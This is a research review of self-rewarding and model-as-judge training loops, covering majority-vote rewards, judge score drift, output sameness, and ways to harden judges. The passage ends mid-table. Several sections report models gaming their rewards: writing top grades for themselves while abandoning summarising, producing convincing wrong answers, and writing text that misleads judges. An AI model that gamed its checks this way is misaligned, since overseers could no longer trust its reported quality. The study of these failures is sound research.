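In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give what they call the first rigorous guarantees for repeatedly training a model on its own rewards. In their analysis, the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it, $r_t(y\mid x)=\log\pi_t(y\mid x)$, so the model does not read or grade anything.

Putting this reward into the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective shows what it does:

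$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{\log\pi_t(y\mid x)/\beta}=\pi_t(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

With $\beta=1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them. An answer that starts out a third more probable than another is 1.8 times as probable after one round and nearly 10,000 times as probable after five, whether or not it is right.

The main theorem limits how often the final model remains unsure of its own favourite answer. Let $y^*_T(x)$ be the most probable answer after $T$ rounds with $n$ samples each. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the chance that it has a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is at most

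$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\sqrt{\frac{1}{cn}}+\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n\,\big(1+\sqrt{cn}\big)^{T-1}}}\,\right)$$

Here $c$ is the lowest probability that any model in the sequence assigns to its most likely answer, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely answer and the second most likely. $\kappa_0$ measures the starting model's uncertainty as the average of one divided by the probability of its most likely answer.

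The paper attributes the success of self-rewarding to the second term in the bracket, which shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, so a poor start matters less and less. But the definition of $c$ includes the starting model, so $\kappa_0$ can never be larger than $1/c$. The second term is therefore never larger than the first, and further rounds can at most halve the bracket.

Even a tight bound would apply only to the model's confidence, so a model that initially prefers a wrong answer satisfies the theorem by becoming certain of it. The result does not carry over to loops with written grades, which can contain information that the answer's probability lacks, for example when a model makes an arithmetic error and notices it when checking its work. Such a loop can improve accuracy if the model is better at checking answers than at writing them, which depends on the task.

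### Rewarding the most common answer

In mathematics, a model can also grade itself by vote. It answers a question several times, and the most common final answer counts as correct. *SpeCal* (2026) defines the reward for each response as 1 if its answer matches the majority and 0 otherwise, and GRPO then trains the model on these rewards.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) analyses this method along with others that reward a model's confidence. An exact round of KL-penalised training with penalty weight $\beta$ multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. Suppose a model gives a certain wrong answer 45% of the time, the right one 40% and others 15%. With $\beta=1$ and enough samples for a reliable vote, the wrong answer rises to 69% after one round, 86% after two and 94% after three. On questions where the right answer is the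 most common, the same process removes the mistakes.

Accuracy can rise at first because most models are right more often by majority vote than in a single attempt, and training makes each single attempt behave like the vote. He et al. prove that the model converges on its initial majority answers, assuming that these never change. Under that assumption, accuracy on the training questions should level off at the accuracy of the first vote.

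The experiments turned out worse than that. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. On three sets of competition problems, training on majority votes at first matched or exceeded training on the correct answers. Then the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The most stable settings they found only delayed the collapse to around 1,000 training steps. The theorem does not explain this decline, because the majority answers must have changed for the worse. They probably changed because learning from one question alters the model's answers to others.

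Rewards based on confidence failed in other ways. Rewarding the total probability of a response led to very short responses, since every extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty led to repetition, because repeated words are easy to predict.

Training stayed stable over 600 steps with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. The model moved about half as far from its starting point with 32 problems as with 512. Results on the competition problems improved even after training on 32 problems for which almost every majority answer was wrong, so these gains did not require correct rewards. He et al. suggest that small sets cause only local changes and suit brief training on the very questions a model needs to answer.

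The paper also tests a loop in which the model checks its own answers by reading them. The task was Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression with a given value. Solving it requires a search, but checking a solution takes only a calculation. The model's accuracy as a judge fell around step 200, as the student found wrong answers that the judge accepted, and then recovered to above 50%. The true success rate kept rising throughout, and for an instruction-tuned version it rose from just over 60% to more than 80%. The paper groups this experiment with external rewards, although the same model did the checking. This is the clearest case in this report of a self-graded loop producing a large gain in true success rate, but it covers only one kind of puzzle, which is unusually easy to check.

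### Firmer answers, weaker judgement

Moral questions are at the other extreme, since no calculation can settle them. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained Google's Gemma-4 4B to argue about 156 dilemmas taken from classic novels. For each prompt, the model wrote eight arguments from the standpoint of an assigned ethical theory, then compared all 28 pairs in both orders. If a verdict changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. The judge shared the student's weights, so it changed with the student at every step.

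The model became more decisive after training. On ambiguous moral choices, changing the order of the options reversed its verdict in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3%. Its arguments used "must" and "should" more often and "because" less often. On posts asking for personal advice, the share of indirect replies fell from 25.5% to 6.2%.

Its judgement did not improve. By its own scoring, it accepted the assumptions built into a post 7.5% of the time, up from 5.2%, and scoring by a larger, unchanged model showed a shift in the same direction. It sided with the narrator about as often as before, regardless of which party to the conflict told the story. It picked the correct moral of a fable from five options 53.4% of the time, down from 56.5%. The researchers suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts may adopt the most readily available premise, which is the one in the prompt.

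Two variants of the training showed the same split between consistency and judgement. Each ran only once, and no run used a fixed judge, so it is unclear whether self-judging caused the change or any judge of argument quality would have had the same effect.

The training also affected how the model judged. On 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had rated, it was as accurate as before on the pairs it could decide both before and after training. But the share it left undecided rose from 33.5% to 47.3%, mostly because its verdict more often changed with the order of the arguments. As the student, the same model had become steadier in its own opinions.

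## Why do scores rise when the work does not improve?

Score inflation can happen in three ways. The judge can become more generous, which is called scale drift. The student can exploit the judge's mistakes. Or, if training rewards the grade that the student writes for itself, the student can write a higher one. A real loop can combine all three, but researchers have built experiments in which one dominates.

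### A judge that becomes more generous

In ordinary self-rewarding training, a model uses its own grades to choose the answers it learns from, but nothing trains its grading directly. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds direct training for the grading. The model writes answers, grades them, and then compares pairs of its own gradings to decide which is more accurate. The paper calls this last role the meta-judge.

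The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and fine-tuned it on examples of grading. In each of four rounds, the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and graded every answer 11 times on the five-point rubric of Yuan and colleagues. The average grades determined the winning and losing answers for DPO. Among answers with similar grades, the method picked a short winner and a long loser, which kept answers from getting longer. In the first two rounds, the model also took the answer whose 11 grades varied most and compared its gradings of that answer. The best and worst gradings formed another preference pair, so DPO also trained the model's judging.

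These comparisons came to reward high grades when they should have rewarded accurate ones. When two gradings gave different scores, the meta-judge preferred the higher one 63% of the time at first and 98% of the time after one round of training. The second round therefore mostly taught the judge to give higher grades.

The researchers had successive versions of the judge grade the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to a fixed set of prompts. The mean grade rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 after two rounds. The answers came from one unchanged model, so the judge's scale had moved. The judge also began to give grades such as 4.75, although the rubric allows only whole points.

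Yet the model's answers seem to have improved. Its length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 22.9% to 39.4% over the four rounds. Both results can be true because the preference pairs depend only on the order of the grades, as in the earlier example of a lenient judge.

Generous scoring does harm only when it changes the order of the answers or produces ties, so the judge's rankings matter more than its average score. The researchers tested the rankings on 170 pairs of answers for which GPT-4 had a consistent favourite. The judge agreed with GPT-4 on 51.5% of the pairs before the four rounds of training and 57.4% afterwards. With so few pairs, chance could account for much of that difference, but there is no sign that the rankings got worse as the scores rose.

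Most of the gain in win rate came from ordinary self-rewarding rather than from training the judge. Fine-tuning on grading examples raised the win rate from 22.9% to 25.5%, four rounds of self-rewarding with the same length rule raised it to 35.5%, and the meta-judge added the last 4 points. GPT-4 supplied all of these ratings, so they have the same uncertainty as the win rates in the previous section.

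The drift did cause a problem, because scores could not go above 5. As they approached that limit, the differences between them shrank and the judge became less able to tell answers apart. The meta-judge developed a second bias, towards the grading that came first. When two gradings gave the same score, it chose the first 88% of the time, up from 48%. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reports that this bias held back improvement in the third round, and the last two rounds trained the model only to answer. The drift would have caused problems sooner in a loop that filtered answers with a fixed score cut-off.

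### When the grade is the reward

The Meta-Rewarding judge became generous as a side effect of comparing its own gradings. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested a more direct route, in which the reward is whatever grade the model writes. (Wireheading means manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing the task.)

A short argument shows why such a reward favours inflation. Suppose that writing the top grade always pays 1 and that an honest grade pays at most $r$, which is less than 1. Future rewards count for less by a factor $\gamma$ per step. A model that always writes the top grade collects $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots=1/(1-\gamma)$. A model that grades honestly once and then does as well as possible collects at most $r+\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The difference is

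$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\left(r+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)=1-r>0$$

so honesty loses at every step, however good the answer is. The argument identifies the best strategy but cannot tell us whether a few hundred steps of training will find it.

To find out, Africa and Ting trained two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 steps under three conditions. The tasks were single-digit arithmetic, deciding whether a film review was positive, and summarising a news story in one sentence. The table gives the results for summaries. Inflation is the average grade minus the average accuracy, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

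| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What sets the reward? | Inflation on summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| External reward | No | Measured accuracy | – |
| Grade ignored | Yes | Measured accuracy | about 0.55 |
| Grade as reward | Yes | The model's own grade | about 0.92 |

The two self-grading conditions used the same prompts and differed only in whether the grade set the reward. That difference accounts for about 0.37 of the inflation. The other 0.55 appeared even though inflating the grade earned no reward. Some of that 0.55 may come from the accuracy measure, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. Even a good summary shares only some of the reference's words, so an honest grade of 0.8 would look inflated.

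When Llama's own grade was its reward, it largely abandoned the summarising task. Its reward approached 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 under external reward. Once nearly every summary gets a top grade, the reward barely distinguishes good summaries from bad ones, so nothing keeps them from getting worse. Mistral also inflated its grades, but it still reached an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic.

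Inflation was much lower for film reviews, at about 0.20. When the reward ignored the grade, inflation was near zero or negative for both reviews and arithmetic. Africa and Ting suggest that ambiguous tasks make inflation more attractive because honest work is rewarded less reliably. A cap on inflation may also explain part of the difference. A grade cannot exceed 1, so inflation cannot exceed 1 minus the accuracy, which is at most 0.20 for a model that is right 80% of the time. The experiments covered two small models and the simplest manipulation, changing one number.

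The self-rewarding systems in the previous section do not directly reward a model for the grades it writes. Yuan and colleagues trained their model on the answers that won, not on the text of the grades. Grades can still rise because the judge and the student share weights, or because the student learns to produce answers that the judge overrates.

### Wrong answers that the judge accepts

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured this kind of exploitation on school mathematics problems, using the known answers as a hidden check. The student, the small open model Qwen3-4B, wrote four answers to each training problem and judged them without seeing the correct answer. It was then trained with DPO to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. The student had to answer in a short, fixed format with its reasoning mode off, which kept its accuracy low.

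After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of the answers to 1,319 test problems, up from 72%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. These are averages over three runs, which varied little.

The gap between acceptance and accuracy has a simple formula. Let $a$ be the student's accuracy, $u$ the chance that the judge accepts a wrong answer, and $v$ the chance that it rejects a right one. The judge accepts a share $p$ of all answers, made up of right answers that it does not reject and wrong answers that it accepts:

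$$p=a(1-v)+(1-a)u$$

Subtracting the accuracy gives the gap:

$$p-a=(1-a)u-av\;\le\;1-a$$

The inequality holds because $u$ cannot exceed 1 and $av$ cannot be negative. In one of the three runs, the judge accepted about 96% of right answers throughout, but the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 65% to 91%, so the wrong answers account for the whole rise in scores.

| Student and task | Starting accuracy | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
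|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, short answers | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B, short answers | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning before answering | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3-4B, factual questions (TruthfulQA) | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

The bound follows simply from the fact that a judge cannot accept more than 100% of answers. The experiment shows how close training came to that bound when accuracy was low. The main limit of the finding is that the gap was not large everywhere in the table. It was only about 0.09 to 0.13 when models could reason before answering and got 76 to 88% of the problems right, and on the factual questions the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than were right.

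The judge shared the student's weights, so drift in the judge's scale could have produced the same rise. Zhou checked this by having the original, frozen judge mark the new wrong answers. On a subset of 128 problems, it accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the figure rose from 44% to 93%. The wrong answers had become more convincing to the same judge, and the ones it accepted were shorter on average than before.

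A control experiment kept the same data and algorithm but replaced the judge's verdict with a check for an exact match to the known answer. The gap moved by less than 0.01, and accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points. This means the inflation in the judge's scores came from using its verdicts to choose the preference pairs, not from training on preference pairs in itself.

### Other judges accept the same mistakes

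Judges not used in training also accepted more of the student's wrong answers. The table gives the percentage each one accepted in one run.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the student itself) | 65.1 | 90.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9 | 76.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 | 56.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4 | 91.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 43.8 | 55.2 |

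Requiring all three model families to agree helped less than it might seem. If the three judges made mistakes independently, they would all accept a wrong answer $0.906\times0.568\times0.918$, or 47%, of the time. They actually did so 55% of the time, because a plausible mistake tends to fool all of them. For two judges, let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be their chances of accepting a given wrong answer. If they decide separately, the average chance that both accept is as follows, with bars for averages over all wrong answers:

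$$\overline{q_1q_2}=\bar q_1\,\bar q_2+\mathrm{Cov}(q_1,q_2)$$

If two judges' errors were unrelated, the chance that both accept a mistake would be the product of their separate chances. The actual chance is higher when both judges accept plausible mistakes more readily than obvious ones, because the covariance between their errors is then positive. The same holds for larger panels. Adding judges still lowers the acceptance rate a little, but not for the most plausible mistakes, which every judge is likely to accept.

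Zhou then used the three-judge panel's unanimous verdict as the reward. The panel accepted 73% of the new student's wrong answers, up from 41%. A Qwen3-14B judge outside the panel accepted 85%, up from 56%. The student's accuracy did not change. To satisfy all three judges at once, the student had to find mistakes that were convincing in general, which is probably why the outside judge accepted so many.

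Exploitation does not happen in every run. With Google's Gemma-3-12B as both student and judge, three of five runs showed clear inflation and two showed none, although only the random seed differed. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that exploitation also varied with the judge's bias. The researchers planted four biases in a judge, one at a time, and trained students on two datasets. Students exploited the biases towards certain words and towards self-praise on both datasets, but two of the eight combinations of bias and dataset showed no exploitation. The researchers suspect that the rewarded behaviour was too rare in those two cases for the student to come across it. This fits the reweighting formula for repeated selection, under which training can amplify only what the student already sometimes produces.

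Scores can also rise without better work when the student is allowed to reason. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same kind of school mathematics with worked solutions. The reward was the probability that the model would reply "Yes" when asked whether its answer was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost matching a model trained with the known answers. When training continued, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising, and the solutions filled up with empty assurances that the answer was the only logical one.

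This result exposes a weakness in the bound, which limits the gap to 1 minus the student's current accuracy. A student that starts at 90% is safe only as long as training does not lower its accuracy. In Rentschler and Roberts' experiments, averaging the verdicts of four judges made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse. Showing the judge the right answer on 1% of the training problems largely prevented it. Over a shorter run, results differed little between a judge that changed with the student and one that stayed frozen, which suggests that scale drift played only a small part.

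Self-judging can also become more reliable. *StraTA* (2026) trained an agent to identify its own problematic steps. The agent's accuracy, measured against GPT-5.5's judgements, rose from 72.6% to 90.1% over 50 training steps. Self-judgement contributed only a small part of the reward, and the rest depended on whether the agent completed its task.

### Making the judge answer first

A judge told to solve the problem itself before marking a student's answer can still accept most wrong answers. In Zhou's test, with the student's answer in the prompt, the judge accepted 71.9% of them. Requiring the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the student's, and to accept only a match, reduced this to 1.2%, even though the student's answer was still in the prompt.

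If the judge reaches its own answer independently, it can accept a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake. It therefore accepts wrong answers no more often than it gets such problems wrong:

$$u\le 1-s$$

where $s$ is its accuracy on the problems that the student got wrong. The judge solved 93% of the problems, which limits $u$ to about 7%. A rate of 71.9% is far above that, so the judge that was merely told to recompute cannot have been working independently of the answer in front of it.

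The remedy also prevented inflation when used as the training reward. In three runs, the judge solved each problem without seeing the student's answer, and accepted that answer only if it matched the judge's own. It accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The student's accuracy stayed roughly flat.

These tests suit the remedy unusually well. The judge and the student are the same model, but the judge solved 93% of the problems and the student about 20%, because the student had to answer without its reasoning mode. The judge would have a much smaller advantage in a loop where the student already works at its full ability. The answers also have to be short enough to match exactly, which rules out essays and most advice.

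Zhou found that having a judge solve the problem first can widen the gap between its acceptance rate and the true pass rate. In the test, which involved no training, judges picked the best of 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems. Solving the problem first cut the gap from 0.378 to 0.227 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but raised it from 0.588 to 0.637 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

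*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) found the same split with much stronger models. For each of four small tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight programs in each of 12 rounds, and the best two from each round served as the basis for the next. Half of each program's score came from tests that the search could use, and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Hidden tests then showed which programs were correct. The table shows how many of the 96 programs in each of two runs scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests. It covers only the two tasks where this happened.

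| Task | Ordinary judging | Judge answers first |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Parsing written durations | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

In the interval task, the winning program merged intervals that did not touch. The judge found the faulty line and correctly described what it did, but cited it as a reason for full marks. In the duration task, the judge's own solution accepted malformed input, so the judge rewarded programs that had the same fault. In one run, the programs ended up exactly as accurate as the judge's solution.

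Gozel proposes a quick test before relying on a judge, having it attempt each task and checking its solutions. Opus solved the interval task in one of three attempts, whereas a smaller judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, solved it in all three. Under ordinary judging, only 4 of 96 programs fooled Haiku. Neither model solved the duration task. But the test does not explain Opus's perfect result on intervals. A judge that is right a third of the time could easily have committed to a wrong solution, so the result may have been partly luck.

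The study is small, and its author is founding a company that assesses automated judges. It also surveys eight popular evaluation frameworks. None of their 24 relevant default set-ups makes the judge answer first, and nine instruct it to work through the problem with the answer already visible, the approach that failed in Zhou's test.

### Do judges that reason hold up better?

Many tasks have no answer for the judge to commit to, but developers can at least let it reason before it gives a score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a test of this on 54 code repositories that experts had rated. Five rounds of revisions to the judge's instructions did not raise its agreement with the experts past a ceiling. In the sixth round, the researchers only moved the judge's explanation ahead of its score, and exact agreement rose by 9 points to 52%.

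Better agreement in a test does not guarantee better training, though. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of judge as sources of reward. Their "gold" judge, OpenAI's large open model gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores. Some gave a score straight away, while others first learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning. Each small judge then supplied the reward for training three student models with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps.

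For every student trained by a non-reasoning judge, that judge's scores climbed, usually to the maximum of 9, while the gold judge's scores rose at first and then fell. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, allowed a higher peak and delayed the fall but did not prevent it. Neither a KL penalty nor marking criteria that the gold judge had written for each question prevented the fall.

When students were trained with reasoning judges, the gold judge's scores kept rising. The judges' agreement with the gold judge before training would not have predicted this. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement, a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning reached 87.8 and a 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning reached 85.9, yet the gold judge rated the students of the 4-billion-parameter judge higher.

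The higher scores did not reflect better answers. Scores had risen slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then shot up, so the researchers read the outputs of a student based on Llama-3.1-8B. It had stopped doing what users asked and instead wrote text that misled the judge about the quality of its answers. The researchers inspected more than 100 outputs, and all of them followed this pattern. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times but could not fix the problem.

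The same student also fooled GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, which judged the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark by comparing pairs of answers. The student scored 89.6%, above the 85.2% of Google's far larger Gemini 2.5. Students based on the two other models scored lower.

This may be partly because the judges were trained to imitate the gold judge's reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without that step, students exploited them but scored badly with the gold judge. A small judge that copies a larger one's reasoning may also copy its weaknesses, so a student that learns to exploit one can exploit both. The gold judge was not an independent check on quality here, and the researchers found the problem only by reading the outputs.

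### A score that hardly moves when the code breaks

The way developers add up a judge's verdicts can also hide inflation. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026) repeated an earlier evaluation of three versions of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on 421 coding problems. One was the original model, and the other two had been trained with GRPO, one on the results of running its code and the other on a judge's verdicts. The judge, Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, read the code without running it.

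In the first evaluation, 0.42% of the judge-trained model's answers were not valid Python. In the repeat, 66.90% were invalid, mostly because of an extra closing bracket. Yet the model's score fell only from 96.67% to 93.95%.

The score was Pass@32, the chance that the judge accepts at least one of 32 answers to a problem. The judge accepted 61% of the invalid answers and 83% of the valid ones. If each answer had an independent 60% chance of acceptance, the chance that the judge would reject all 32 would be $0.4^{32}$, less than one in a trillion. Real acceptance rates vary between problems, so the score was not closer to 100%, but most of the damage still does not show in it.

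The judge's scores for the original and the judge-trained model differed by 16 points with one attempt per problem, but by only 0.7 points with 128. Scores based on running the code differed by 22 points with one attempt and 16 points with 128. A syntax check was enough to expose the damage without running the code. Counting only accepted answers that were valid Python cut the judge-trained model's single-attempt score from 68% to 28%.

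The model trained on test results broke almost as badly, with 63% invalid answers compared with 0.4% for the original model, so the broken code is not evidence that training on a judge's verdicts caused the damage. Damaged files or a fault in loading the trained models could explain why they broke, but we cannot tell from the surviving records. The judge also marked the two evaluations at different times, so a change in its marking could have contributed to the small fall in the score.

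In a controlled test, Fetanat added one extra bracket to about 60% of the original model's answers and had the judge mark them again. Pass@32 fell by 0.24 points. When none of the programs could run, the judge's score was still 91.9%.

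## Do outputs become more alike from one generation to the next?

In theory and in experiments with images, repeated selection by one fixed judge makes outputs more alike. There is less evidence for language models. Most studies compare different models at one point in time, or one model before and after training, and only a few follow a loop through several generations.

### Two kinds of sameness

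Researchers can measure sameness within one model and sameness between models by converting each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if the answers have nothing in common. For $n$ answers $e_1,\dots,e_n$ from one model to one prompt, sameness within the model is the average over all pairs:

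$$S_{\text{within}}=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

For sameness between models, each pair has one answer from model A and one from model B:

$$S_{\text{between}}=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\cos(a_i,b_j)$$

If $S_{\text{between}}$ is as high as $S_{\text{within}}$, asking a second model adds no more variety than asking the first model again.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) applied both measures to 25 models, using 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. Similarity among one model's answers to the same request averaged above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between two models it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, so a second model often added little variety. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two Qwen models gave identical answers.

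A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a comparison. Jiang and colleagues gave only the similarity of answers to different prompts, 0.1 to 0.2. But two answers to the same prompt share a topic, vocabulary and format even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed answers from 43 of the original models in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found that pairs of answers to the same prompt with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20 and 32% of those pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% of all same-prompt pairs in one of the original tests.

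The outputs are therefore still somewhat alike after the correction, but nobody knows whether people's answers would vary more. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out with a small crowdsourced pilot, then dropped it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

Counting ideas avoids the problem of interpreting distances. If idea $i$ makes up a share $s_i$ of the answers, the effective number of ideas is

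$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i s_i\log s_i\Big)$$

which equals 5 when five ideas are equally common and approaches 1 when one dominates. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. Among the answers that offered a single metaphor, the effective number was 1.86. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

The models also gave less common answers when the prompt encouraged them to. Across the 12 topics, the strongest rewordings cut the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 34% of the answers that a labelling model could classify. But the effective number of ideas did not rise significantly. Rewording prompts could give a loop somewhat more varied training data, if its judge does not filter out the unusual answers.

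### Do judges reward typical text?

A preference for familiar text could explain why training makes outputs more alike. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this preference typicality bias. They model the reward for an answer as

$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+\epsilon(x)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real usefulness, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under a pretrained model, and $\epsilon$ is noise. A positive $\alpha$ means that typical answers earn extra reward.

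In the HelpSteer dataset, people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. Across 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers to the same prompt, raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which pretrained model supplied the probabilities. These are human ratings, so they do not show that judge models have the same bias, but a judge trained on such ratings could learn it.

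Putting the biased reward into the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

When several answers are equally useful, training raises the probability of each to a power above 1 and rescales, so common answers gain probability relative to rare ones. This bias toward common answers therefore matters most for jokes, stories and other tasks with many good answers.

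The formula covers a single round. Over several rounds, the result depends on whether the judge scores typicality against a fixed standard or against the current student's outputs. Suppose each student becomes the reference for the next. After $k$ rounds, the exponent is $1+k\alpha/\beta$ with a fixed standard and $(1+\alpha/\beta)^k$ with one that is updated to match each student. With $\alpha/\beta=0.5$, an answer that starts out twice as common as an equally good one is 11 times as common after five rounds under the fixed standard and about 190 times as common under the updated one.

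Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared the averages with scores from reward models and judge models. The models' scores agreed clearly less with the human averages among answers that people rated about equally. Some of that drop would occur with any judge, because correlations fall when there are only small differences to detect. The result suggests that judges give different scores to answers that people consider equally good, but it doesn't show that they favour the more typical one.

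### Writing changes more than judging

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) directly tests whether a judge's preferences follow the student's writing. It tracks two families of open 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through the stages of their training, so it compares earlier and later versions of a model, not generations of a loop. Both families start with a pretrained base model, which developers fine-tune on example answers and then train with DPO. OLMo-2 has a further stage of reinforcement learning.

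Each version wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. A story's surprise was the average of $-\log p$ over its tokens, where $p$ is the probability that the other family's base model assigned to each token. Stories from the trained versions were less surprising than those from their own base model, by 7.0 to 9.2% for OLMo-2 and 24 to 25% for Zephyr. Nearly all of the drop came when the models learned to imitate example answers, before any training on preferences.

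*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models lose the most variety during fine-tuning on examples, while others lose the most during DPO. It also finds that models can be more varied than the text they are meant to match. Imitation can pass on specific habits. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes research that traced a recurring story pattern, involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in one open model's training data. Developers who share such data could make their models more alike without using a judge.

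To test the models as judges, Nik Khah and Bahreini showed each version 200 pairs of stories by the other family, in both orders. They measured how the chance of choosing a story depended on its surprise score, holding length constant. When asked which story was better, no trained judge favored the more predictable one by as much as one percentage point more than its base model did. With only ten prompts, the true shift could be larger, with an upper bound of 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 for the pairs that differed most.

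Other habits changed more:

| Judging habit | OLMo-2: base, final | Zephyr: base, final |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of length, asked which is "more creative" | +0.005, +0.108 | +0.121, +0.202 |
| Effect of length, asked which is "better" | −0.069, −0.158 | +0.071, +0.175 |
| Average change in choice when the order is swapped ("more creative") | 15 points, 37 points | 15 points, 21 points |

A positive length effect means that the judge favours longer stories. Length came to matter more to every judge in the table, but OLMo-2 increasingly favoured shorter stories when asked which was better. The trained judges were also unreliable when the question used the word "creative". One version of Zephyr chose a story with its words shuffled over the original 87% of the time.

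These results fit a judge whose preferences stay roughly constant better than one whose preferences change with the student. But even a small constant preference compounds. OLMo-2's base model favoured the more predictable story of an average pair by about 2.3 points. If half of the first student's stories were predictable, and a judge with that preference picked one story from each random pair to train the next student, predictable stories would make up 61% of the total after ten rounds and 91% after fifty.

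A growing preference for long or short stories could have a larger effect than the order in which they are shown. Developers can cancel the effect of order by showing the judge each pair in both orders, but this doesn't remove a preference for length.

The study does not establish what happens in self-rewarding training, because no judge graded stories from its own family. Each family's final model did predict the later versions' stories much better than its base model did. If a model grades its own work higher because that work is easier for it to predict, self-judging could make stories more alike faster than these results suggest.

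Preferring predictable stories is also not always a bias. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to produce pairs of stories that differed only in predictability, but some of the less predictable stories contained contradictions. When the two researchers read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, they preferred the more predictable one in six of them.

### Loops that run for several generations

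In *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained language models on their own output for three to five generations. "Performative" means that a model's behaviour changes the data it receives later. For example, people whom a chatbot serves badly may stop using it, so their requests disappear from its next training set. The researchers simulated this without real users by cutting one group's share of the prompts on a fixed schedule, regardless of how well the model served that group.

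In the main test, models learned to continue news articles. Right-leaning articles were the advantaged group, and the share of prompts from left-leaning articles, the disadvantaged group, fell from 40% to 22% over three generations. The researchers either fine-tuned the latest model further or trained the base model on the latest model's output. No judge selected the data. The table gives the percentage of Llama 3.1 8B's continuations that a classifier labelled right-leaning, on a test set split evenly between left- and right-leaning articles.

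| Training | Start | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
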